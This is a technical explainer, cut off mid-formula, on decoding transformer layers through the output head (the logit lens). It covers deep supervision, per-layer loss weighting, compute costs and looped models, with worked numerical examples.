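# Training transformers so that every layer can be decoded through the output head, and whether this makes them easier to interpret

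## How a transformer's output head can read its earlier layers

A transformer, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, processes text through a stack of layers. In an ordinary transformer, the output head, which predicts the next word, uses only the last layer's result. But all the layers pass on vectors of the same size, so the output head can be applied to any of them, and developers can train the model so that this produces a sensible prediction at every layer. Researchers disagree about whether this training makes the model easier to interpret, meaning that people can more easily work out what it computes and how.

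### From tokens to a prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, a list of *d* numbers, which the layers then change in turn. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) puts the usual depth at 12 to 96 layers or more. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward network then processes each position separately. Each part adds an update to the vector rather than replacing it.

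If h₀ is the embedding of a token and Fₗ is everything that layer l adds at that position, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ, and therefore hₗ = h₀ + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₗ.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Vectors must have equal length to be added, so every hidden state has *d* numbers, from the embedding to the last layer.

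The output head works in two steps. It normalises the last hidden state, which brings the numbers to a standard scale, and then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U. That matrix has one row of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the state, number by number, and summing gives that token's score, or logit, and the score is high when the state points in the same direction as the row. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

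p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the score of token i.

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that such a distribution assigns to the correct token. It is zero when that probability is 1, and ordinary training adjusts the network to lower its average over a large body of text. KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how much a distribution q differs from a distribution p over the same vocabulary. It is zero when the two are identical and large when q assigns little probability to tokens that are likely under p. Swapping p and q usually changes the result.

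### The logit lens

Nothing in the shape of U ties it to the last layer. Applying the whole head, unchanged, to an earlier hidden state gives

pₗ = softmax(U · norm(hₗ)),

and this readout is the logit lens. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. At the last layer the formula is simply the model's real output. At earlier layers, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out, it amounts to setting the updates of all the later layers to zero. The readout at layer 10 is what the model would output if layers 11 onwards added nothing. It need not resemble what the model will in fact output.

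For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, a stream of two numbers, and no normalisation. The rows of U are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, −1) for C. After the first layer, the state is (1, 0), and the second layer adds (1, 0) to it.

| Hidden state | Scores for A, B, C | Probabilities for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 1: (1, 0) | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
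| After layer 2: (2, 0) | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |

Both layers favour A, the second more strongly. If A is the correct token, cross-entropy falls from 0.41 to 0.14 (in natural logarithms), and the KL divergence between the final distribution and the early one is about 0.12. Real heads normalise the hidden state, which would erase the difference in this example because (1, 0) and (2, 0) point the same way and so normalise to the same vector. In a real model, the readout therefore changes when the hidden state changes direction, but not when it only grows longer.

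In 2020 nostalgebraist applied the lens to the 48-layer version of GPT-2, printing the top token at every other layer for a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. This version of GPT-2 has hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave tokens of the right part of speech or register, and layers after that gave better candidates. After "an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" at an earlier layer and later settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it changed from "million" to a comma, but the text had "billion". The final top token usually ranked high by the middle of the network. A course page from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University gives a clearer example, in which successive readouts for "Miles Davis plays the" are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet".

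The lens almost never showed the input token. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected a gradual shift like the one Jurafsky and Martin describe, in which the stream represents the current token in the lowest layers and usually the next one in the highest. In GPT-2, the readout after the first layer was already closer, by KL divergence, to the final output than to the input. An addendum to *interpreting GPT* qualified this finding, because KL divergence is not symmetric and the jump was much smaller when measured from the input's side. Input tokens also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000.

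Another prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. Earlier readouts at that position showed almost no sign of it, even though the network already had the information it needed from the repeated phrase. At the position where "plasma" first occurred, the early layers had kept it at an unusually high rank, and attention may have retrieved it from there late in the computation. As nostalgebraist cautioned, the lens shows only part of what the activations contain.

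Not every model refines its prediction smoothly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, traced the probability of the forbidden word through a 28-layer model. The probability stayed near zero up to layer 21 and changed sharply between layers 22 and 27, where successful and failed attempts diverged. The paper interprets the flat stretch as a sign that the model had not yet settled on any token. The flat readout alone cannot establish this, because the probability would also stay near zero if the earlier layers represented the word in a form the output head cannot read.

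### Why the readout often fails

*interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why the method might work, though it isn't obvious that it should. First, each layer adds to the stream, so a vector stays as it is unless a layer adds something that changes it, and the directions that carry meaning tend to stay the same unless training gives some reason to move them. Second, training usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. The squares of ten changes of 0.1 sum to 0.1, compared with 1 for a single change of 1.

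*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited in 2026, gives another reason why the output head can partly read earlier layers. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan" because the concept may be useful at later positions, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. In other texts, "basketball" is the next word. If the network uses the same direction for the concept in both situations, the output head can partly find it in both.

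But ordinary training doesn't enforce these tendencies, because the cross-entropy loss scores only what the head reads from the last hidden state. An earlier state has to be useful to the layers above it, and those layers can read directions that the head does not. Anything stored at right angles to every row of U, for example, adds nothing to any token's score. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding mostly interacts with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for passing information between layers.

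Suppose the first layer in the example above had stored its result as (0, 1), a quarter turn from (1, 0). The head would then compute scores of 0, 1 and −1, giving B a probability of 0.67 and A only 0.24. The second layer could add (2, −1) to reach (2, 0) as before, so the model's output would be exactly the same, but the lens would name the wrong token at the first layer. Rotating every layer's directions in the same way would not affect the lens, because U would rotate with them. The lens fails when the directions differ from one layer to the next, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift.

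They found this failure in several models from 2021 and 2022. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, the lens gave no interpretable prediction before layer 21 on a sample passage, even in a modified version that kept the model's last layer in the readout. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, the reverse of what nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2. The lens therefore extracts different kinds of information from different models, and a reader who doesn't know which kind it is showing can easily misread the output.

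Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens is biased towards some vocabulary items and against others, whatever the text. They averaged each item's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer, and compared the two averages. The KL divergence between them was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The same measure between the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits.

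Part of the cause is that the head comes to depend on any constant vector that later layers add on average, and the lens leaves that vector out. Drift accounts for more of it. An analysis of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model computed how the stream's dimensions vary together at each layer and compared the results for every pair of layers. Once two outlier dimensions that dominated the comparison were removed, the similarity fell steadily as the layers got further apart, and the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. A change in these statistics does not prove that any given feature has moved, since layers also add new information. But a readout fitted to one layer tended to lose more accuracy on another layer the less similar the two were (a rank correlation of −0.78), which suggests that drift affects what a fixed readout can recover.

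When the output head fails to read information from a hidden state, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) provides a more recent example, in which Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, had to count the entities mentioned in its prompts. The output head produced the wrong number, even though a probe, a small predictor trained separately on the hidden states, recovered the count almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) from the positions where the entities appeared.

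The problem persists in models newer than those on which researchers first noticed it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the failure at middle layers well documented. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how models choose between writing systems, analyzed only the last ten layers, where the readouts were legible. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) attribute the uninterpretable readouts of earlier layers to the assumption that all layers share the same coordinates. One remedy is to translate each state before the head reads it. The tuned lens does this with a learned map for each layer, and the Jacobian lens does it with an averaged derivative. The other remedy is to change the model by giving the earlier layers their own prediction loss.

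### Decodable, used and understood

Even if either remedy succeeds and the head decodes a sensible word from a middle layer, the model may not use that word, and a person who sees it may not understand the computation.

Decodability is the easiest property to check. A researcher applies the output head to a layer's hidden state and measures the cross-entropy against the correct tokens, or the KL divergence from the model's final output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the tokens a logit lens produces show at most what can be recovered from a hidden state. Later layers may ignore or overwrite that information.

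Testing whether the model uses the information that the head reads requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change a hidden state and observe the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. In the first, the logit lens at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the token "Tower". Copying that hidden state into the same layer of the Colosseum prompt changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so the state carries something that the later layers use to name the city. However, the experiment copies the whole vector, not just the part that the head reads as "Paris", so it doesn't show whether that part caused the change. A negative result can be inconclusive too. Barez and colleagues note that a model may behave as before after researchers remove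 some information because it holds a second copy or has another route to the answer.

Understanding a model also requires explaining how it computes the variables it stores. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* separates methods that do this from methods that only find the variables. For example, suppose a model is given (3 + 4) × 2. If a lens showed "7" at a middle layer, and changing the 7 altered the answer, that would be good evidence that the model works out the bracket first, but we still wouldn't know how it adds 3 and 4. Barez and colleagues likewise score causal validity and human interpretability separately when they evaluate a method.

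There is little experimental evidence about what people learn from a readout. Lincroft and colleagues first had thirteen philosophy graduate students try the logit lens on their own prompts. Nine of the ten who finished found something that looked interesting, but one was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". The team then built a browser tool that combines the lens with interventions, and compared it with an existing teaching tool in a trial with 61 non-experts. The trial detected no difference in what the two groups knew afterwards, but it also could not show that the tools were equally good. The participants were beginners learning what a language model is, so the result has little bearing on what a trained researcher would gain from the same display.

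## Training every layer to feed the same output head

Deep supervision trains a model with a prediction loss at each of several intermediate layers as well as at the last. In the form most relevant to interpretability, all the predictions come from the model's own output head, which is trained together with the layers.

### The loss and its gradient

The total loss is a weighted sum of cross-entropies (CE), one for each layer:

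total loss = Σₗ wₗ · CE(pₗ, y).

The probabilities pₗ are the ones the logit lens computes at layer l. The vector y has a 1 for the correct next token and a 0 for every other token, and wₗ is the layer weight. Ordinary training sets the last layer's weight to 1 and all the others to 0. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama models with this loss so that the models could stop at an intermediate layer and output its prediction, which is known as early exit. *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) applied the same loss to image classifiers and to the language models BERT and GPT-2.

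Training uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the network. Leaving normalisation aside, the score of token i is zᵢ = uᵢ · h, where uᵢ is row i of U and h is the hidden state. Cross-entropy equals log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) minus the correct token's score, so its derivative with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ − yᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of token i and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. The derivative of zᵢ with respect to h is uᵢ, so the gradient on the hidden state is Uᵀ(p − y), the sum of the rows of U, each weighted by its token's error pᵢ − yᵢ.

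A hidden state also affects every layer above it. Since hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ₊₁(hₗ), the chain rule gives the full gradient gₗ at layer l as

gₗ = wₗ · Uᵀ(pₗ − y) + (I + Jₗ₊₁)ᵀ · gₗ₊₁.

Here Jₗ₊₁ is the derivative of the next layer's update with respect to its input, and the identity matrix I comes from the residual addition. Attention adds similar terms from later token positions. The direct term, wₗ · Uᵀ(pₗ − y), is small when the head already decodes the correct token from the state. The rest of the expression, the returned term, is small when the later layers can turn the state into good predictions, however the state encodes the information. In ordinary training, every layer below the last has only the returned term.

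In the earlier two-layer example, with states (1, 0) and (2, 0) and A as the correct token, the losses were about 0.41 and 0.14. Layer weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give a total of about 0.22. At the first layer, the errors on A, B and C are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying each error by its row of U, which is (1, 0), (0, 1) or (−1, −1), and adding the results gives (−0.42, 0.15). The direct term is 0.3 · (−0.42, 0.15) ≈ (−0.13, 0.05). Training moves against the gradient, so it adjusts the first layer's weights to raise the state's first number, which raises A's score, and to lower the second, which lowers B's score.

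The returned term depends on what the second layer does. If that layer always adds (1, 0), J is zero and the gradient at the second state passes down unchanged. That gradient is 0.7 · (−0.15, 0.10), or about (−0.10, 0.07), so the total gradient on the first state is (−0.23, 0.12).

In this case the two terms point in roughly the same direction, but they don't in the rotated version of the example, where the first layer stores its result as (0, 1) and the second adds (2, −1) to reach the same final state.

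| First hidden state | Loss at layer 1 | Loss at layer 2 | Ordinary loss | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

Only deep supervision distinguishes the two models. Under it, the rotated model's loss is more than twice the other's, and the direct term on the rotated model's first state, about (−0.25, 0.17), pushes that state back towards the direction that the head decodes as A.

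However, the direct term can only change the state's direction, because a real head normalises the state. It also cannot alter anything that a layer stores in directions orthogonal to every row of U. If Elhage and colleagues' finding about the unembedding also holds for deeply supervised models, those models' layers still have plenty of room for information that does not appear in the readout.

The head also compresses the signal heavily. The error p − y has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by Uᵀ leaves only *d* numbers. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that several families of open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, lost 95–99% of the error vector's length in this step. What remained was only weakly aligned with the original error, with a cosine similarity mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 (1 would mean the same direction). Those models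 had a loss only at the last layer, but the algebra is the same at any layer. Deep supervision gives early layers a shorter path to this signal but doesn't add information to it.

Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) tested training without the returned term in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*. They split small Llama-style models into blocks, gave each block its own prediction loss and stopped the gradient at the block boundaries. With 400 million parameters and four blocks, the final cross-entropy was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than the 2.42 from ordinary training, depending on the design of the extra losses. When every block had to predict the next token, the later blocks barely improved on the first block's loss. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia, because each block predicts for itself and does little to prepare useful input for the next. Their blocks had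 separate prediction networks and they ran each configuration only once, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a shared head. But the result suggests why deep supervision normally keeps both terms.

### One shared head or one for each layer

Training also changes the head. The gradient on row i of U is Σₗ wₗ(pₗ,ᵢ − yᵢ)hₗ, again ignoring normalisation. The row for the correct token therefore moves towards a mixture of the hidden states from all layers, and the rows for wrongly favoured tokens move away from it. Early layers usually make larger errors, so they influence the head more than they would through their layer weights alone. If "trumpet" has one direction at layer 10 and another at layer 40, a single row cannot match both and becomes a compromise between them. The total loss falls further if the two directions also move closer together.

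In *Telescopic Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained a 20-layer model with prediction losses at only three depths, then decoded layer 5, which had no loss, through the output head. The perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy) was 1,412, compared with 49,152 for guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. Retraining only the head reduced it to 177, still about six times the perplexity of a model whose early layers had received the loss themselves. The new head therefore removed much of the excess perplexity, but removing the rest required changes to the layers.

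The alternative is to give each layer its own head, so that training no longer pushes the layers towards common directions. In the rotated example, a separate head for the first layer could swap the rows for A and B. It would then assign A a probability of 0.67 at (0, 1), without changing the state. Separate heads can make every layer readable while letting each layer keep its own coordinates, as the tuned lens does.

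Jiang and colleagues compared a shared head with separate heads for each layer in vision transformers that classify ImageNet images. The shared head made hidden states more similar from layer to layer, as the argument above predicts, and accuracy at each layer was about the same. When the models could exit early on images they were confident about, the shared-head model was 77.96% accurate with a 1.36-times speedup, and the separate-head model was 78.32% accurate with a 1.42-times speedup. ImageNet has only 1,000 classes, so these results are weaker evidence about heads with vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more.

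Separate heads also add many parameters to a language model. Jiang and colleagues calculate that they would increase GPT-2 from 117 million parameters to 542 million, and GPT-3 from 175.6 billion to 233.7 billion. Elhoushi and colleagues chose a shared head partly because it makes training faster and uses less memory during training and inference.

Layers cannot share an output head if their hidden states have different widths, because each row of U must be the same length as the hidden state. *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) nests models of 500 million, 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters inside one another. The larger models have wider hidden states, so each of the three models needs its own head. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller version of this architecture, so their model also had three heads. *Bypass Observation* (Tong and Yu, 2026) proposes a compromise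 between shared and separate heads, in which a single head also receives the layer's number and can decode each layer differently. The design is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. Such a head would need fewer parameters than separate heads, but it could also learn a different translation for each layer, which would again weaken the pressure towards common coordinates.

### Predicting the text or the final layer

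So far, every layer's target has been the next token in the text. An early layer can instead learn to match the last layer's distribution, which is a form of distillation (training one predictor on another's outputs). Its loss is then −Σᵢ p_L,ᵢ log pₗ,ᵢ, where p_L is the last layer's distribution, and the error in the direct term becomes pₗ − p_L instead of pₗ − y.

In the two-layer example, this changes the unweighted gradient on the first state from (−0.42, 0.15) to (−0.28, 0.05). The gradient is smaller because the last layer gives A a probability of only 0.87. It would be zero if the two layers made the same prediction, even if both were wrong. Implementations usually treat p_L as a constant in this term, an operation called stop-gradient. Otherwise, training could also lower the loss by making the last layer's prediction more like the early layer's.

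A readout from a layer trained on true tokens is that layer's best prediction of the text, whereas a readout from a layer trained on distilled targets is closer to a prediction of the model's output. Distilled targets may therefore suit someone who wants to know what the model is about to do.

Training for closer agreement with the final layer can reduce accuracy. Godey and Artzi trained their Matryoshka suites for both, and in a 200-million-parameter trial they gave the distillation loss a share of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. As the share rose, the smaller models' distributions came steadily closer to the largest model's, but average cross-entropy was best at 0.3. The largest model began to fall behind at 0.5, and at 0.7 all three sizes were worse. Jiang and colleagues used no distillation loss, arguing that the shared head already aligns the early layers with the late ones.

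Moon and colleagues also trained some blocks to predict the token after next as well as the next one. Doing this at the first of four blocks narrowed the gap to ordinary training from 0.075 to 0.062 in the 400-million-parameter model, but doing it at every block except the last widened the gap to 0.086. They suggest that an early block benefits from keeping information about tokens further ahead because many layers remain to use it, while a later block mainly loses precision.

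### From image networks to language models

Deep supervision was first used to help train image networks. In a deep network, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing before it reaches the first layers, and adding a loss at an intermediate layer gives it a shorter path. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) describes two early versions. Lee and colleagues' deeply-supervised nets put a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, on every hidden layer and added all the losses together. Szegedy and colleagues attached small auxiliary networks to a few layers. *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (2019) says GoogLeNet had two of these. According to *Contrastive Deep Supervision* (2022), later versions also trained the earlier classifiers to match the deepest one's predictions.

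*Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that adding losses through simple classifiers attached directly to hidden layers can make very deep image networks less accurate.

In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues at Google (2019) brought the idea to language modelling with a 64-layer transformer that predicted text one character at a time. At first, their transformers of more than ten layers trained slowly and predicted poorly. Adding prediction losses at the intermediate layers helped considerably. When they removed these losses and kept everything else the same, the model scored 1.158 bits per character instead of 1.062 (lower is better). The intermediate predictions had separate classifiers, all of their losses ended by the middle of training, and the finished model did not use them.

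*Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (Elbayad, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes a translation model from Facebook AI Research with a classifier at each of the decoder's six blocks. The model can stop early on easy words and use an intermediate prediction as its output. Elbayad and colleagues trained it by minimising a weighted average of the six losses. They used six separate classifiers for their smaller German–English dataset, but for the larger English–French one they tied the classifiers' weights, which made them a single shared head. They had therefore trained a multi-exit model with only one classifier five years before Jiang and colleagues described their own as the first to need only one.

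Elhoushi and colleagues applied the approach to large decoder-only models because of what they had seen in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama. On one coding prompt, the model needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers before the token it would eventually output became the top prediction and stayed there. Even a perfect rule for stopping early would have saved only about a quarter of the computation, so they changed the training instead.

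### The cost of reading every layer

The output head is a very large matrix because the vocabulary is large. Decoding a layer through it takes little compute when a researcher inspects a few sentences, but a lot during training, when it happens for every token in the data.

Tong and Yu estimate the cost by counting multiplications per token. In a standard layer, attention uses four matrices of size *d* × *d*, which makes 4*d*² multiplications. The feedforward network usually has an inner width of 4*d* and two matrices, which makes another 8*d*². A layer therefore needs about 12*d*² multiplications. The head multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with V rows, where V is the size of the vocabulary, and needs *d*V. The relative cost of reading one layer is

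*d*V / 12*d*² = V / 12*d*.

GPT-3 has V = 50,257 and *d* = 12,288, so each reading takes about 34% as much arithmetic as a layer. Llama-3 8B has a larger vocabulary (128,256) and a smaller width (4,096), so the simple formula gives 261%. Tong and Yu's more exact count, which uses the real shape of the model's layers (13*d*² instead of 12*d*²), gives 241%. Reading all 32 layers instead of only the last would therefore roughly triple the arithmetic of the whole model, whereas reading every layer of GPT-3 would add about a third. The ratios should be much the same for training as for generating text, because the backward pass through a matrix takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, whether the matrix belongs to the head or to a layer.

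The formula agrees reasonably well with other calculations. For Moon and colleagues' 24-layer model, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 and a width of 1,024, it predicts that one extra head adds about a tenth of the model's computation. They calculated 9% for the design that needed the least extra computation. Running time is harder to predict. Elbayad and colleagues reported that using six classifiers instead of one added only about 1% to training time on English–French, although with a vocabulary of 44,000 and a width of about 1,000, the five extra classifiers should have roughly doubled the arithmetic. Something other than arithmetic, such as communication between the 128 processors they used, probably determined the speed.

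Memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Holding the scores for every layer at once requires storing batch × sequence length × layers × V numbers. For Llama-3 8B and a single sequence of 4,096 tokens, that is about 1 gigabyte per layer at two bytes per score, or 34 gigabytes for all 32 layers. But the direct term at one layer depends only on that layer's scores, so a program can compute them, reduce them to a gradient of *d* numbers per token, and discard them before starting the next layer. Moon and colleagues used the same method to keep only one set of scores in memory when a block predicted two tokens.

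Tong and Yu list several ways to reduce the arithmetic. Reading only every fourth layer cuts the extra arithmetic to about a quarter, and reading only selected token positions reduces it in the same way. Replacing U with the product of two thin matrices of rank 64 would cut the arithmetic for each reading in Llama-3 8B to less than 2% of the full amount, and a special vocabulary of about 8,000 items would also reduce it greatly. But the last two methods give the intermediate layers a different head, so they no longer train those layers to feed the model's own output head.

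Training can also use less compute by supervising different layers at different steps. Elhoushi and colleagues found that applying every layer's loss at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate. For one 32-layer model, they applied the loss to every eighth layer and shifted the selection by one layer each step, so each step used four layers' losses and every layer was supervised once every eight steps. Zhang and colleagues instead pick one depth at random at each step and always add the full model's loss. If layer l is picked with probability πₗ, the average gradient is the same as if every layer's loss were included with weight πₗ, but the gradient at each step is noisier. Their run took 131 GPU-hours, compared with 149 for a model with losses at three fixed depths.

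Training every layer at least some of the time seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the random choice to three depths, perplexity at layer 5 rose to 2,693. In another run, whose sampling rule never chose the first layer, that layer's perplexity was 6,740, compared with 81 when it was sampled. These models had three heads and three widths, so perplexity might rise less at the layers between the chosen ones in a model with one head and a constant width. Still, the results suggest that a loss at one layer may not make its neighbours decodable.

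### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers, F, several times in one forward pass. If hᵣ is the state after iteration r, then hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ). Every iteration produces a vector of the same size, so the output head can decode any of them, and the loss is the same as before but computed over iterations instead of layers.

Sharing weights changes how the gradient acts. In an ordinary stack, a loss at layer 3 trains only the first three layers and the head. In a loop, all passes use the same weights and their gradient contributions are summed, so a loss after the third pass also changes what the block does on the eighth. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of these models, *Looped Transformers*, that where to place the losses and how far to send their gradients are separate decisions. With four passes, a loss at the end can train the block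 through all four. Adding a loss after the second pass gives the first two a more direct signal, while blocking the gradient at that point means the final loss trains the block only through the last two.

Existing models differ on both decisions. Huginn applies a loss only after the last pass and backpropagates it through at most eight passes. It also varies the number of passes during training, so a state that comes halfway through one run may be the last in another, which resembles supervising one random depth at a time. Ouro, a looped model designed to stop after different numbers of passes, applies the next-token loss at several of them.

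On tasks with known steps, each pass can have its own target. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) uses puzzles in which, for example, Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, and the model must name who comes three steps after Ben. The target is "Max" after the first pass, "Eve" after the second and "Kai" after the third, and the same reader decodes all three. A later stage of training drops the intermediate targets to test whether the model still follows the steps without them. The next-token version of deep supervision would set "Kai" as the target after every pass, which rewards a model for reaching the answer early rather than for showing the steps.

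*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) makes a closely controlled comparison of this kind. Its models follow eight links through a small graph in eight passes. There are five pairs of models, and both models in a pair start from identical weights and are trained on the same data. One has a loss only at the end, while the other also has the average of seven intermediate losses, each with its own step as the target. The extra losses increase the overall size of the gradient, and the design does not correct for this, so the larger gradient could explain part of any difference within a pair.

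A loss after every pass also encourages each pass to finish the whole task. *Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (2026), a speech recognition paper, therefore applies the loss only after every c-th pass. The c − 1 passes in between can refine the representation without having to produce a transcript.

Intermediate steps can appear without deep supervision. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), looped models learned to follow a chain of links with a loss only on the final answer. Ordinary stacks of the same depth, with eight times as many parameters, failed under the same training and succeeded only with a lower learning rate or supervision of their intermediate layers. In most runs, the looped models took about one step per pass when they had enough passes. Linear probes could decode the intermediate steps, and causal interventions confirmed that the models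 used them. Because the probes were trained separately, the result does not show whether the output head could have decoded the steps too.

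## How the losses of different layers are weighted

An early layer cannot predict the text as well as a late one, because fewer layers have contributed to its hidden state. That state may also hold information that later layers need but that doesn't directly help predict the next word. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of the country that contains Mount Fuji is". An early layer might identify the country as Japan, from which a later layer can retrieve "Tokyo". A prediction loss at the early layer rewards a higher score for "Tokyo" or, if the layer cannot yet produce that, for words that often follow "is", such as "the", but not for "Japan". A hidden state has only *d* numbers, so a large weight on this loss may push out information that would have improved the final answer, while a very small weight leaves the early readout poor.

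A loss does not train the layers above the one it is applied to. So only the last loss trains the last layer, however heavily the other losses are weighted, while every loss trains the first layer. The losses compete in the lower layers and in the output head.

Early layers also have more influence than their weights alone would give them, because their errors are larger. In the earlier two-layer example, the unweighted direct terms had lengths of about 0.45 and 0.18, so with equal weights the first layer's term is about 2.5 times as long as the second's. Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 reduce that ratio to about 1.2. This imbalance is the main argument for giving later layers more weight.

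### Rules that depend on depth

The simplest rule gives each of the L layers the same weight, wₗ = 1/L. Adding up the losses without weights amounts to the same thing, and *ELBERT* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as common practice in early-exit versions of the language model BERT. Jiang and colleagues tested equal weights on a 12-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet and found that the shallow layers were more accurate, and the last layer less accurate, than with weights that rise with depth. They attribute this to the shallow layers' larger losses, which make up a disproportionate share of the total.

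Their preferred rule raises the weight in proportion to the layer's number:

wₗ = l / (1 + 2 + … + L) = 2l / (L(L + 1)).

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, had used the same rule to favour the higher layers when training T5, a model that reads one text and writes another, to exit early. They found that the full model mostly performed as well as it did after ordinary training.

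Elhoushi and colleagues let the weight rise quadratically in LayerSkip. If the first layer is number 1, the weights before normalisation are

e · l(l − 1)/2 for every layer below the last, and (L − 1) + e · (L − 1)(L − 2)/2 for the last.

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights makes them add up to 1. The number e, between 0 and 1, sets how much the losses of early layers count, and e = 0 gives ordinary training. Elhoushi and colleagues justify the steep rise in weight from layer to layer by noting that prediction is easier in later layers. They also describe each layer's weight as proportional to the sum of all earlier weights, but their formula adds up layer numbers. The rule they describe would make the weights grow exponentially.

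The formula always gives the first layer a weight of zero, so the head is never directly trained to decode it. Elhoushi and colleagues set the scale e to 0.1 or 0.2 when they pretrained models on general text and code, and to 1.0 when they fine-tuned models on code alone or on one task, where they found they could use a larger value.

### Learned weights

Instead of fixing the weights, training can adjust them along with the rest of the model. Xie and colleagues did this with ALBERT, a relative of BERT that applies the same layer repeatedly and is therefore a looped transformer. One classifier reads the state after each of its 24 passes. Each pass except the last has a trainable number tᵢ, and its weight is

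wᵢ = σ(tᵢ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−tᵢ)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. The last pass gets L minus the sum of the other weights, where L is the number of passes, so the weights always add up to L.

Every tᵢ starts at 4, which makes the first 23 weights 0.98 and the last about 1.41. The derivative of the total loss with respect to tᵢ is σ′(tᵢ) · (CEᵢ − CE_L), where CEᵢ is the loss after pass i and CE_L is the loss after the last pass. Whenever an earlier pass predicts worse than the last, training therefore lowers its weight and raises the last pass's weight by the same amount. Over a long enough run, this would move the weights towards ordinary training, which uses only the last pass's loss. The starting value slows this shift because the sigmoid is nearly flat at 4, so a change in tᵢ barely alters the weight. In a short fine-tuning run, the weights may stay close to equal.

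ELBERT was more accurate than two earlier early-exit methods with the same amount of computation. But it also had a new rule for deciding when to stop, so the comparison does not show whether learning the loss weights helped.

### Ouro's exit probabilities

Ouro's loss weights can differ from one token to the next. The model runs a stack of layers up to four times, and the output head decodes the state after each loop (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*). The stack has 24 layers in the smaller version and 48 in the larger one, so the losses apply at only four points among 96 or 192 layer applications.

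After loop t, a small linear function called the exit gate reads the hidden state and gives a probability λₜ of stopping there. The probability of reaching loop t and stopping is

p(t) = λₜ · (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₜ₋₁),

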